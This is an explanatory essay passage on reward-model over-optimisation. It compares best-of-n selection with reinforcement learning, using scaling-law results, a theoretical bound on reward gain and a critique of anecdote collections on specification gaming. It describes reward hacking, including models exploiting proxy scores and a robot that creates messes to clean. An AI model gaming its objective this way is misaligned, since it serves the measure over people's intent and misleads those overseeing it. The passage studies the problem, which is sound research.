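Gao and colleagues measured how two methods exploit the same learned score, one by selection alone and the other by training a policy. People often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or *gold*, reward. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the gold reward.

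*Best-of-n* sampling is gradient-free. The language model writes n answers, and the user keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used PPO. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, and wrote d for its square root. The gold reward followed different curves for the two methods:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

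reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n reward peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the chosen answer worse, even though its proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n reward formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

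At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning had both improved the gold reward less and damaged it less than best-of-n selection had. A policy can change in ways that affect neither reward and still increase the divergence, so this result doesn't show that training is safer than selection. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-n.

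Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, although Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. A penalty on the KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, but they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

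PPO did not differentiate the reward model, so this experiment compares selection with a gradient estimated from scores. *Direct alignment* methods, by contrast, use an exact gradient. They skip the reward model and fit the language model to recorded preferences by minimising a differentiable loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods over-optimise too, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Even with an exact gradient, the objective was still an imperfect measure of good answers.

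Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a limit that applies to any method. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The optimiser learns about them only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. However it uses those comparisons, its average gain in true reward is at most

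σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose σ = 1 and pM = 100. The logarithm is then about 5.3, so the gain cannot exceed about 3.3, however far the policy moves from the original. Beyond that point, further optimisation can raise only the proxy's score. The limit comes from how much the comparisons reveal, and a gradient adds no information about what people prefer.

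Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised answers by best-of-n and by *exponential tilting*, which gives each sampled answer a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. Tilting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For both methods, the highest true reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), and the fits were almost equally good (R² of 0.992 and 0.991 with the smallest proxy and noiseless comparisons). For that proxy, log M fitted nearly as well as √(log M), so the exact form of the curve is less certain.

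Aouad and colleagues left training a policy to future work. Tilting only reweights answers the original model has already written. Training can make a model produce answers it would almost never have given before, and the proxy may be least reliable on those. Their results suggest that over-optimisation depends heavily on the quality of the score, but do not show that reinforcement learning and selection find the same exploits.

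### Where the methods are used, and which stories people tell

Engineers tend to choose gradient-free methods for simulators with stiff contacts, if-then rules and discrete designs, which are also the simulators most likely to contain cliffs and numerical errors. Gradient-free projects could therefore encounter more exploits even if the choice of optimiser had no effect. Suppose 30 per cent of projects with rough simulators encounter an exploit, compared with 5 per cent of projects with smooth ones, whatever method they use. If 80 per cent of gradient-free projects and 20 per cent of gradient-based projects use rough simulators, their exploit rates are 25 and 10 per cent. Someone who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that gradient-free search made exploits two and a half times as likely.

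The published stories do not include even those totals. Lehman and colleagues gathered 90 submissions through digital-evolution mailing lists and chose about a third for a "greatest hits" collection, with the contributors of the chosen stories as co-authors. This was a sensible way to preserve knowledge that researchers had mostly passed on in conversation. But nobody counted the ordinary runs, so the collection cannot show whether exploits occur in one run in ten or one in 10,000. It also cannot show that other methods produce fewer exploits, because the call went only to researchers in that field.

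Ordinary publications, by contrast, underreport exploits. According to the same paper, researchers usually treat an exploit as an obstacle, fix the bug and leave the episode out of what they publish. Exploits are therefore probably more common than the scientific literature suggests, but less common than a reader of the anecdotes might think.

Anecdotes collected from other fields show similar behaviour. Dharna and colleagues collected 26, including 16 new first-hand accounts, and they describe models trained with reinforcement learning as "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives. They selected their cases too, so this does not establish that reinforcement learning is more prone to exploits than evolution. But it undermines any argument that evolution must be unusually prone to them because there are so many stories about it.

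Lehman, who helped organise the earlier collection, writes that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary computation has seen an intuitive fitness function lead to unwanted behaviour. He attributes this to incomplete or wrong objectives. One of his examples, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is an office-cleaning robot that earns a point for each mess it cleans and learns to make new messes. The score would reward that behaviour whether an evolutionary algorithm or a gradient-based learner controlled the robot.

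He also points out that evolutionary experiments usually run in sparse simulations, where a failed objective wastes only time and researchers can revise it as often as they like. Researchers therefore have many chances to see exploits and little reason to hide them. A robot trained among people would need a better objective from the start, because its early mistakes could hurt someone.
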